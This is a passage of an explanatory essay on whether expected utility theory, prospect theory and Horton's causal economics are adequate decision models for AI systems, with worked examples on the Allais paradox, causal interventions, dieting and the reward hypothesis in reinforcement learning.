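# Are expected utility and behavioural economics adequate decision models for AI systems in the real world?

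## Expected utility, prospect theory and what AI needs from a decision model

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. Behavioural economics has been its main rival since the late 1970s, and rests on experiments in which people did not choose as expected utility theory predicts. Both supply decision models, which are formal accounts of how an agent chooses, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from both. Some critics think neither suits the conditions AI systems work in, where actions cause their results, drawbacks come long before benefits, and the agent must act with missing information and limited computing time. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what the model is for.

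One use of a decision model is design. An agent's designer has to settle what counts as a better choice, and Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, divides this task into choosing a decision theory and working out how to implement it. Another use is prediction, since people who test or rely on a system want to know what it will do in untested cases. The last is representing users. A program that recommends pensions or medical treatments needs some account of what its users want and how much risk they will accept.

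A theory can pass one of these tests and fail another. Expected utility might be a sound rule for a program that manages savings but a bad description of how the savers make decisions. Prospect theory, the main behavioural model of risky choice, may predict their decisions better, but few savers would want the program to copy their mistakes.

Even a theory meant only to describe people can predict their choices correctly and be wrong about how they make them. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, points out that a person who followed expected utility would have to put a number on every outcome of each option, multiply each number by the outcome's probability and add up the products. Economists mostly concede that nobody does this, and claim only that people choose as if they did. Behavioural economists often claim that their own models describe how people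 actually decide, but Moscati thinks they shouldn't, because the arithmetic in prospect theory is even harder. That difficulty doesn't rule out using either theory to design an AI system, since a computer can do the arithmetic easily, at least when the list of outcomes is short.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has as its example a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. Its average payout is $180. Expected utility theory replaces the dollars with utilities, numbers that represent how the agent values each outcome, and takes the average of those:

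EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In this theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest EU. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the money. The lottery's EU is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 17.32 + 0.2 × 14.14, or about 13.02, which is the utility of roughly $170. The agent would therefore sell the lottery for $175, although it pays $180 on average. This caution comes entirely from the curve of the utility function, because the probabilities enter the sum unchanged.

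Why should anyone take an average? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 by starting from preferences instead of utilities. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
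- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent mixes A and B, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery C, its ranking of the two mixtures matches its ranking of A and B.

Continuity also lets us measure utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Two travellers with identical numbers may therefore differ greatly in how much they care about the trip, and a system that serves both cannot add up their utilities without a further assumption about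 how the scales compare.

Every axiom can be disputed. Completeness holds automatically if "preference" means whatever the agent picks when it has to pick. But if a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, an agent may have no such judgement, and a chatbot doesn't show that it has one by always producing an answer. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

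Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with their probabilities attached. Outside a casino they rarely do, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a version of the theory in which the agent brings its own. Savage starts from states of the world, which are the facts that the agent is unsure of and cannot control. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Take a cook who wonders whether to add one more egg, possibly rotten, to an omelette. Adding it leads to a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten; leaving it out leads to a small omelette either way. Savage proved that if preferences over acts satisfy certain axioms, they fix both a utility function u and a probability function P, and the agent ranks each act f by

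U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

If the cook gives a fresh egg probability 0.9, and the large, small and ruined omelettes have utilities 1, 0.8 and 0, adding the egg has an expected utility of 0.9 and leaving it out has 0.8. The theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that no one could carry out, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

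### The Allais choices

Independence has been the most problematic axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of lotteries. When asked to pick one lottery from each pair, many people make a combination of choices that no utility function can reproduce. In the version below, someone draws one ticket from a hundred.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
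|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2, the sure $2,400, over L1. Many of the same people choose L3 over L4, because they will probably win nothing either way and one extra losing ticket seems worth accepting for a bigger prize.

Now put both choices into the formula. Preferring L2 to L1 means

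u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500).

Preferring L3 to L4 means

0.67u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) > 0.66u(0) + 0.34u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66u(0) leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so no values of u satisfy both, however much the person likes money or fears risk.

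Professionals also show this pattern, including when payoffs depend on events rather than stated probabilities. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two choices that depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. In the first, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it rose further. The second choice was the same except that neither option paid anything after a fall or a rise of less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the bet. Overall, 53% of the managers chose the certain $25,000 in the first case and the bet in the second, which violates independence.

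One way to defend the theory is to describe the outcomes in more detail. If getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than just getting nothing, then L1 and L3 don't share a "$0" outcome, and the contradiction disappears. The formalism allows this, since most decision theorists let an outcome include any fact that matters to the agent. But if the theorist may redescribe the outcomes after seeing the choices, it is hard to say what choice would count against the theory. This is a much bigger problem for predicting choices than for designing a system, where the builder fixes the outcomes in advance.

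### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman kept the idea that people weigh up outcomes and changed both ingredients. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of final wealth. They also respond to probabilities unevenly. In the 1992 version the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain x, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for a loss x.

The exponent makes each further dollar count for a little less, and the 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The weighting function is

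w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. Where a gamble has several possible gains, the weight on each is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better), and losses work the same way from the bottom up.

A coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100 has an expected value of $25. At these parameters, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.421 for a gain and 0.454 for a loss. The gain has a value of 150^0.88, or 82.2, and the loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or −129.5. The total is 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −24, so the model predicts that the player will refuse the bet.

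The same parameters reproduce the Allais choices. If the value of $2,400 is set at 1, L2 scores 1 and L1 scores 0.924, while L3 scores 0.346 and L4 scores 0.339. The model therefore ranks L2 above L1 and L3 above L4, as people do. This pattern comes from the weighting function, in which raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005.

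These numbers are medians of individual estimates for only 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Tversky and Kahneman had each student choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The qualitative pattern was strong, with 22 of the 25 avoiding risk for likely gains and unlikely losses and seeking it for unlikely gains and likely losses. Individual answers were much noisier, and students' valuations of the same gamble in different sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average. The fitted formula is also inaccurate in places. It implies that people would need a possible gain of about $274 to accept a coin toss that could lose them $100, but the students' median answer was $202.

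Later work supports loss aversion on average but suggests that it is a less reliable description of any given person. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, a little below 2.25. But Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys with real incentives on representative samples of Americans, totalling 3,000 people, and found that around half were loss tolerant, meaning they would accept gambles with a possible loss even at unfavourable odds. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may be why studies of students had found so much of it. On this evidence, a financial assistant that assumed a coefficient of 2.25 for every customer would misrepresent many of them.

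### Payoffs that arrive later

Neither formula so far includes time, which economists usually add with a discount factor. Exponential discounting multiplies the utility of a payoff t periods away by δ^t, with δ a little below 1, so the total is u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies everything after the present by a further factor β, also below 1, so the total is u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

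The extra factor makes an agent change its mind. With β = 0.7 and δ close to 1, an agent takes 100 units of utility today over 120 tomorrow, because it values tomorrow's 120 at only 84. Offered 100 units in thirty days or 120 in thirty-one, it prefers to wait for the 120, because it values the two options at 70 and 84. When the thirtieth day comes, it switches to the 100. An exponential discounter never switches in this way. Few engineers would want a planning system to do so, but many users do, and an assistant that helps such a user save has to decide whether the user wants the original plan or the later choice.

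### Seeing and intervening

All of these formulas use probabilities without recording where they came from. A barometer shows why this matters. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* traces the example to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1969.) A high reading goes with fine weather, so anyone who sees one has good reason to plan a picnic. But pushing the needle up with a finger doesn't change the weather. Air pressure causes both the reading and the weather, and the finger breaks the link between pressure and needle.

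An intervention sets a variable from outside, independently of its usual causes. If the person moving the barometer needle first looks up the air pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle and the weather will still agree, even though the needle has no effect on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as "surgical", meaning that any effect it has on the weather must come only through the needle. Setting the needle with a random device would meet this condition.

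A structural causal model makes this exact. It is a set of equations, one for each variable that the model explains, and each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. For the barometer two will do:

Reading = Pressure

Weather = f(Pressure, Other conditions)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that a modeller represents an intervention by replacing the equation for the variable in question with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Here "Reading = Pressure" becomes "Reading = high". The equation for the weather does not contain the reading, so the weather stays the same. An intervention can change variables that depend on the one it sets. In the entry's example of a gas grill running at full heat, setting the flame to low changes the meat from well done to rare but leaves the gas supply at high.

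Suppose pressure is high on half of all days, and the weather is fine on 90% of high-pressure days and 20% of the others. The probability of fine weather given that someone sees a high reading, P(fine | reading high), is 0.9. If someone sets the needle high, the probability, P(fine | do(reading high)), is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, the same as if nobody had touched it. We can also use the model to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular wet, low-pressure day would have been fine had someone pushed the needle up. We keep that day's pressure and other conditions, change only the equation for the needle, and solve again, and we find that the day would still have been wet.

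Suppose an agent values a fine day at 10 and a wet one at 0, and loses 1 for the effort of pushing the needle. If it learned from weather records and treats its own push as one more high reading, it computes 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 for pushing against 5.5 for leaving the barometer alone, so it pushes. With the interventional probability, pushing is worth only 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5, so it leaves the barometer alone. Both calculations use the same expected utility formula, but only the second gives the right answer. People seem to grasp the difference without being taught it. In four learning experiments reported in *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005), participants learned a causal system only by watching it, then made different predictions depending on whether they believed that someone had observed an event or produced it.

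The notation can look more precise than it is. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* discusses a dispute in epidemiology over whether P(mortality | do(obesity)) means anything, since the effect on survival will generally depend on whether people change their weight by diet or by exercise. An AI system that treats "reduce the patient's weight" as a single action has the same problem.

### What the critics object to

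The economist Andrew Horton (2024), in *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)*, argues against both theories as foundations for AI and proposes replacing them with his own theory, causal economics. He first objects that they model a decision as a single-period lottery, with discounting added afterwards. Real decisions run over many periods, during which an agent learns and changes course.

He also objects that the theories leave out causation. Someone who trains for a new job puts in years of effort and loses wages, and any better salary that follows is a result of that effort. A list of payoffs with probabilities and discount factors can include both the effort and the salary but omit the fact that one produces the other. A defender can reply that Savage's acts already specify what follows from each choice in each state, and that an outcome can be as long and detailed as a whole career.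 That is true, but the agent then needs causal knowledge before it can apply the formula, and neither theory explains how an agent gets that knowledge.

Another criticism of expected utility is that it assumes information real agents often lack. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent is given its probabilities, and Savage's has one for every event, but a real agent often has to spend resources to get information or faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty without reliable probabilities. The cook can still use expected utility to decide whether to check the doubtful egg by breaking it into a saucer first. Checking raises the value of the decision from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, so it is worthwhile if washing the saucer lowers that value by less than 0.08. But this calculation requires the 0.9 probability that the egg is good. The 1992 form of prospect theory can attach weights directly to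 events with unknown probabilities, but the modeller has to estimate those weights from past choices.

Moscati's point that people cannot do the calculations also applies to machines when the problem is large enough. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps, for example, has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare. Both theories define the best option without accounting for the computation needed to find it, and in their basic form they have no rule for when to stop calculating and act.

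## Horton's proposal to replace both theories with causal economics

Horton (2019) presented causal economics in *Causal Economics* as a theory of human behaviour to succeed prospect theory, with examples including dieting, crime and public finance. Five years later, *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)* proposed nearly the same equations as a basis for AI, arguing that machine learning has to mirror human reasoning as closely as possible. The proposal therefore depends on two claims, that causal economics describes people better than its rivals do and that a better description of people makes a better design for a machine. Horton argues at length for the first claim and mostly assumes the second.

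### Outcomes and causal coupling

In Horton's theory, an outcome runs over many periods, and in each period it can contain a sure benefit, an uncertain benefit, a sure cost and an uncertain cost. For example, people who decide to lose weight know that they will be hungry and sore. They are less sure how many pounds they will lose each month, and they may injure themselves. Horton calls the sure costs "deliberate" because the agent chooses to bear them, and argues that the older theories miss them by treating every result as a matter of chance.

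Horton also requires every outcome to contain both a cost and a benefit, at least one of which causes the other. This axiom, called causal coupling, reflects the proverb "no pain, no gain". For example, founders invest before they earn, and patients change their habits before their health improves.

Many outcomes don't contain both a benefit and a cost. Someone may inherit money from an aunt they never met, or lose a house to a fire. The formal axiom is that if the total benefit is above zero, the total cost is too, which excludes the inheritance. The axiom doesn't apply to the fire, which brings no benefit, but Horton's explanation that each outcome contains both would exclude the fire as well. A system that manages a household's money has to plan for both windfalls and disasters.

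Horton replies that every outcome rules out others, so it always involves some lost opportunity and some avoided cost, and that uncertainty is always uncomfortable. On this reading, the fire has a benefit because the owner no longer has to repaint the kitchen. But if these count as costs and benefits, every outcome satisfies the axiom, including a slot machine's payout, and the axiom no longer separates Horton's outcomes from the lotteries Horton objects to. Lost opportunities also don't cause benefits. For example, turning down a job in Leeds is a cost of taking one in York, but it doesn't make the York job pay well.

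The axiom also has a timing condition, which gives the wrong results if taken literally. In *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)*, Horton adds up the numbers of the periods that contain benefits, does the same for costs, and requires the total for benefits to be larger. A plan with costs in months 1, 2 and 3 and a benefit in month 4 is exactly the sort of decision Horton has in mind, but it fails because the cost months add up to 6 and the benefit month to only 4. A sofa that the buyer enjoys in months 1 to 4 and pays for in month 5 passes, with a total of 10 for benefits and 5 for costs. (Numbering the months from 0 gives the same verdicts.) Comparing average dates would fix the problem, which may only be a slip in the notation.

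A bigger problem is that the axiom, as Horton writes it, sets conditions only on signs and dates, not on causation. The agent that pushes up the barometer needle accepts a sure loss now and expects a fine day later, so its plan meets every condition. If it relied on weather records, it would push the needle under Horton's theory just as it would under expected utility.

In Horton's definition of an outcome, the benefit results from the cost or the cost from the benefit, but Horton gives no equation for the size of one in terms of the other, as a structural causal model would. The closest equivalent is the "causal coefficient", the extra benefit that an extra unit of cost causes. Horton says that agents have an incentive to act when it exceeds 1. This is sensible advice for an agent that already knows how much benefit its efforts cause, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to find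 that out.

### The value function and its weights

Horton calls one complete way that things could turn out an event. In simplified form, its value is

E = the sum over all periods t of [bₜ + w(pₜ)Bₜ − cₜ − w(qₜ)Cₜ]

Here bₜ is the value of the sure benefit in period t, and cₜ is the size of the sure cost. Bₜ and pₜ are the value and probability of the uncertain benefit, and Cₜ and qₜ are the size and probability of the uncertain cost. The function w distorts probabilities, much as in prospect theory. All of these quantities are the agent's own estimates. In the full version, Horton uses different functions for benefits and costs, and these also differ between events that are good overall and events that are bad overall.

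A plan can lead to several events, and its value is

V = Ψ₁E₁ + Ψ₂E₂ + … + ΨₙEₙ

where Ψᵢ is the weight on event i. The agent picks the plan with the highest V, subject to two limits on the cost it will accept.

Horton discounts for delay in the value functions, in w and in Ψ. An uncertain benefit one period away could therefore be discounted at least twice, once in its size and once in its probability. If these two discounts each used a factor of 0.9, the combined factor would be 0.81. Horton doesn't explain how to avoid this repeated discounting.

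The most unusual part of the theory is its weights, which Horton builds from the values of the events, whereas prospect theory builds them from probabilities. The agent ranks the events from worst to best, calculates each one's share of the total value, and passes the cumulative shares through a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the curve is a straight line, an event's weight is its share of the total. For example, an event worth 10 out of a total of 15 gets a weight of 2/3, and the formula then multiplies that weight by 10, using the event's value a second time.

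A small example shows that these weights can violate stochastic dominance, although Horton says they preserve it. Stochastic dominance is the principle that improving some of a plan's results without worsening any never lowers the plan's rank.

Suppose an exercise plan can turn out in two ways, and the values and probabilities are undistorted. In a mild winter, the plan has a net value of 10. In an icy winter, it has an expected benefit of 20, a certain loss of 10 and a 0.2 chance of a fall that would mean a loss of 50, so its net value is 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. Horton's weights contain no probabilities of their own, so the chance of ice enters only through the probabilities inside the event. The total is 10, all from the mild winter, so the mild winter gets the whole weight and the plan scores 10.

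If the exerciser gets better shoes for free, and they cut the chance of a fall to 0.1, an icy winter is worth 20 − 10 − 5 = 5 and the total is 15. The weights become 1/3 and 2/3, so the plan scores 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 10, or about 8.3, which is lower than its score without the better shoes.

This result holds for any such curve, not just the straight line. An event worth nothing gets no weight, so the score equals the value of the better event. Once the worse event is worth something, it gets some weight and lowers the average. Horton's formula seems to have two terms in the wrong order, which makes the weight on the worse event negative. The calculation above corrects this. With the formula as printed, the shoes lower the score from 10 to 5.

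The result conflicts with one of Horton's own axioms, which requires an agent to prefer the plan whose bad event is less likely if everything else is equal. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern, Horton offers no proof connecting the axioms with the formula, so the conflict went undetected. The weights are also undefined when the values of good and bad events add up to zero, as in a plan whose two events are worth 10 and −10, because each weight is a share of the plan's total value.

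An AI system that maximised this function could turn down free safety equipment. People sometimes choose dominated options, especially when the comparison is hard to see, but Horton doesn't present the weights as a model of that mistake.

### Two limits on cost

Each of Horton's agents has a personal trade-off curve, which gives the benefit it requires for taking on a given cost, and a cost threshold, which Horton describes as a psychological breaking point. The agent considers only plans that are on or above its curve and whose cost stays within the threshold, so it doesn't always take the plan with the highest value.

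A plan with a cost of 30 and an expected benefit of 42 has a net value of 12 and returns 1.4 units of benefit per unit of cost. Someone who demands a return of 1.5 will reject it, as will someone who accepts no cost above 25, even if the benefit were 100.

The most promising part of causal economics for representing users is its limits on what a person will accept. A patient may refuse any treatment that lasts more than six months, however good the odds, and an assistant that serves this patient ought to know that. Neither expected utility nor behavioural economics has a natural way to represent such a refusal.

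Horton supports the limits with psychological findings, such as people's attachment to the status quo and their habit of looking for evidence that confirms their beliefs. None of these findings measures anyone's curve or threshold. Measuring them from choices would be hard, because a person who rejects a plan may expect little benefit from it, demand a lot of benefit for each unit of cost, or have a low threshold. Knowing which is true would be useful to an assistant, since better evidence might persuade someone who doubts the benefit but wouldn't help someone whose threshold is below the cost.

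The case for building such limits into the machine is much weaker. Horton traces them to a lifetime of experience and gives the example of fear of heights, which keeps people from things they would enjoy at very little risk. An assistant may need to know about a user's fear, but it has no reason to have the same fear. Horton also holds that external limits such as a budget affect an agent only through its interpretation of them. That makes some sense for people, who can respond to a tight budget by spending less, borrowing or investing. But a software agent with $100 and no credit can't spend $150, however it interprets its budget.

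### Losing 25 pounds

Horton's main example is the question "Should I lose 25 pounds?" In a table, Horton rates expected utility theory and prospect theory "inconclusive" on this question and causal economics "conclusive". Besides the single-period objection, Horton's reasons are that the older theories treat every input as uncertain and reduce a long-term goal to separate daily choices, with no "ownership" of the costs. The table contains no numbers, and Horton never works out whether the person should go on the diet or whether they will.

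Suppose the diet lasts three months, at a sure cost of 10 a month in hunger and effort, and then has a 0.7 chance of a benefit worth 60. Not starting is worth 0. The expected utility of the diet is

0.7 × 60 − 3 × 10 = 12,

so the person should start. A sure cost is just a cost with probability 1, and all three months fit inside the outcome. Horton's own value function also gives 12 if it treats the diet as one event and leaves the probabilities undistorted.

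Now suppose the first month reveals whether the diet will work, and the dieter may quit. We start from the later choice and work back. If the news is good, going on costs another 20 and brings 60, which is worth 40. If it is bad, going on would only cost another 20, so the dieter quits and gets 0. The value at the outset is

−10 + 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 18.

The extra 6 comes from the 0.3 chance of saving 20 by quitting. The option to quit can change the decision. With only a 0.4 chance of success, the diet is worth −6 to someone who must finish it and 6 to someone who is free to quit.

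Expected utility theory can therefore handle early costs, late benefits, learning and changes of course. The calculation above uses dynamic programming, the method of working backwards, to maximise expected utility. *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)*, however, states that economists typically have to put expected utility aside in favour of dynamic programming. Horton's agents do "test" a plan at a small cost and reconsider when they learn something, but Horton gives no formula for what the chance to quit is worth in advance.

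Prospect theory also predicts a choice. If the reference point is not starting, the three-month diet ends in a net gain of 30 or a net loss of 30. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the diet's value is about −4, so the theory predicts that the person will refuse. If they can quit after a month, the possible loss falls to 10 and the value rises to about 5, so the theory predicts that they will start.

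Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also explains why someone might keep putting off a diet. For a strongly present-biased person (β = 0.4, δ = 1) who would have to finish the diet, starting next month looks worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, while starting today is worth −10 + 0.4 × (42 − 20) = −1.2. Each month this person prefers to start the next month, so they never start. This is a long-term goal followed by a series of daily choices, which Horton says behavioural economics can't represent.

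Part of the criticism still holds. The 0.7 has to be the chance that the diet works if this person goes on it. If determined people are more likely to sign up, the success rate among past dieters will overstate that chance for someone whose doctor pushed them into it. Either number can be used in the expected utility formula, and in Horton's. Someone also has to notice that the dieter can quit and that the first month will be informative before the calculation can include either fact.

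Horton makes a better point when he argues that people don't subtract the effort from the reward before valuing the result, as the prospect theory calculation did. If the dieter values the sure loss of 30 and the chance of gaining 60 separately, the total falls from about −4 to about −25, because the whole cost now counts as a loss. An experiment could settle which calculation is right for a diet, since prospect theory doesn't.

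### Whether the older theories are special cases

Horton also claims to have shown mathematically that expected utility theory and prospect theory are constrained versions of causal economics. If so, an engineer could adopt the new theory without losing generality, and could return to either old theory by disabling parts of the new one.

The derivation of expected utility in *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)* doesn't work. Horton sets the value and weighting functions for costs and benefits to zero, sets all their amounts and probabilities to zero, sets Ψ to 1 and keeps only one period. This makes every E zero, so V is zero for every plan. Horton then introduces a new variable, Z, for an outcome that isn't split into cost and benefit, gives it a probability z, and writes the expected utility formula as the sum of v(Z) × z. But Z doesn't occur in the original value function, so the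 formula doesn't follow from the restrictions. Horton's reduction to prospect theory starts with the same zeros and adds a reference point and new weights to get a different formula.

A repaired version of the reduction comes closer to expected utility theory. It keeps one period, drops the sure costs and benefits, leaves the probabilities undistorted, sets every Ψ to 1, and lets each event contain either a gain or a loss. V is then an ordinary expected utility, with gains and losses measured from the agent's starting point. However, this requires giving up the axiom of causal coupling, since a free ticket with a $100 prize has a benefit and no cost. Expected utility theory covers outcomes that this axiom forbids, so it can't be a special case of causal economics with the axiom in place.

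Much of causal economics is a special case of expected utility theory. An outcome can be defined as the whole sequence of costs and benefits, and its utility as their discounted sum. (A theorem in reinforcement learning concerns when preferences over whole histories can take this form.) With undistorted probabilities and a single event, the result is Horton's value function. The limits on cost are then equivalent to removing some plans before choosing. Expected utility theory can't reproduce the distorted probabilities, which come from prospect theory, or the weights based on event values, which violate dominance.

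### The machine-learning recipe

The August 2024 preprint of *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)* recommended combining causal economics with causal machine learning, a family of methods for estimating the effects of actions from data, but gave no procedure for doing so. The article published two months later includes a three-step procedure.

Researchers begin by labelling their data with present and future costs and benefits, both certain and uncertain. In a weight-loss clinic, this would mean recording each month what each patient gave up and gained, and what they had hoped for and feared. One event requires four amounts and two probabilities per month, or 72 numbers a year, before anyone estimates a weight or a threshold. Clinics record body weight and appointments, but seldom how much a patient in January expected to enjoy being slimmer in June.

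They then maximise V subject to the trade-off curve, the cost threshold and causal coupling. Horton proposes using Sequential Least Squares Programming, a standard algorithm that improves a solution step by step while respecting constraints. It is unclear whether Horton means the algorithm to choose a plan for someone whose preferences are known or to work out the preferences from the data. Only the second task needs records of past choices. The algorithm also relies on smooth functions, but V has kinks wherever two events change places in the ranking.

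The last step is an S-learner, where the S stands for "single". Researchers train one model to predict a result from each patient's characteristics and from whether the patient joined the programme. They then run it twice for the same patient, once as a member and once as a non-member, and subtract:

estimated effect = μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0),

where μ is the model's prediction and x stands for the patient's characteristics. If the model predicts a loss of 14 pounds with the programme and 5 without it, the estimated effect is 9 pounds. The estimate is sound only if the data include whatever influences both joining and losing weight, such as motivation.

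This step introduces causation into the procedure, but it doesn't need causal economics, since an expected utility maximiser could use the same 9 pounds. *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)* cites a diagnostic study in which a counterfactual algorithm ranked in the top 25% of doctors and a purely associative one only in the top 48%. That is evidence for causal reasoning in medicine, but it has no bearing on whether every outcome contains a cost and a benefit, or on how to weight events.

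Horton acknowledges several difficulties. Few data sets contain so many variables, especially psychological ones, and labelling them takes a lot of work. The number of combinations may grow so fast that the optimisation becomes slow or impossible. S-learners can also give biased estimates, because the techniques that prevent overfitting may shrink the estimated treatment effect. The theory doesn't include interaction between agents, so Horton suggests adding game theory. Horton also expects political resistance, because *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)* favours flat taxes and user fees over taxes on income, consumption and wealth.

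The computing problem is awkward for causal economics because its case against its rivals rests partly on the limited computing power of real agents. It requires more numbers than expected utility theory, and its added constraints make the best plan harder to find. Like the older theories, it has no rule for when to stop calculating.

### Peer review and the missing test

All three referees of *Causal Economic Machine Learning (CEML)*, whose comments the journal published with the article, wanted more support for the proposal. The first praised the mathematical foundations but asked Horton to test the models' assumptions and compare the models with existing methods, for instance through empirical validation or simulations. Another thought the paper overstated the method's potential and didn't adequately explain why causal economics was superior. The remaining referee said the link to machine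 learning was present "only as an idea", and recommended renaming the section called "Results and Discussion", "since there are no results".

Horton renamed the section and added the three-step recipe, a discussion of the difficulties, and a table comparing the approaches' structure and software, but not their performance. Horton left testing to a "next phase" of research, explaining that it would need suitable data and more experience of deploying machine learning than Horton had. The referees accepted this, and none of them questioned the reductions that begin by setting everything to zero. The journal accepted the paper seven weeks after submission.

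Horton told one referee in 2024 that work was under way with machine-learning experts at large technology companies, using the companies' own data. Searches of the web, medical literature and preprints found no later test, application or criticism of the theory, though citation indexes may list some.

A fair test of causal economics would estimate every model on some people's decisions and then use it to predict other people's decisions, with the same causal estimates available to each model. Fitting past choices is not enough, because causal economics has so many adjustable functions that it could fit almost any record of dieting better than expected utility theory does. To support Horton's claim about AI design, researchers would also have to show that agents built on causal economics choose better plans, not just that the theory predicts which plans people choose.

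## Reinforcement learning as expected utility over whole histories

Expected utility can handle a three-month diet, despite Horton's charge that it covers only one period, because a single outcome can include all three months. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, treats tasks of any length in the same way. At each step the agent makes an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Its designers train it to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. This is a form of expected utility theory, but scoring a task one step at a time restricts the goals a designer can give the agent.

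### A policy as a lottery

A warehouse robot can fetch a box from a shelf or stay in its dock. On 80% of trips, it finds the box and delivers it. On the other 20%, the shelf is empty and the robot drives back. A history is the whole sequence of an agent's observations and actions, so a trip has two possible histories. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. The policy of fetching the box is therefore a lottery, with a 0.8 chance of the history that ends in a delivery and a 0.2 chance of the other.

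Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write the probability of any history of n steps as a product with two factors for each step i:

e(oᵢ | everything before) × π(aᵢ | everything before, and oᵢ)

Here e is the environment, which gives the chance of each observation o, and π is the policy, which gives the chance of each action a. Changing the policy changes the lottery. Since π can depend on every earlier observation, the lottery already allows for learning and changes of plan.

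The probabilities must also be interventional here, because e must give the chance of each observation when this agent chooses the actions. A robot that learns from its own trips estimates that chance directly. But a robot that learns from human drivers' records could repeat the barometer mistake, for example if the drivers set out only when they could see the box from the dock.

### From histories to rewards

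In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out for which preferences this is true. They begin with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u over histories. The axioms allow outcomes of any length.

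A designer can always turn this utility into rewards by paying the agent for each change in it:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h is the history so far, t is the latest step (an observation and an action) and h·t is the history with t added at the end. These rewards add up to the right total, but each may depend on everything that came before, because the four axioms allow every possible history to have its own unrelated utility. To calculate the reward, the agent or its designer may need a complete memory of the past.

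Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In the simplest case, γ = 1, it concerns a delay t and two possible futures, A and B:

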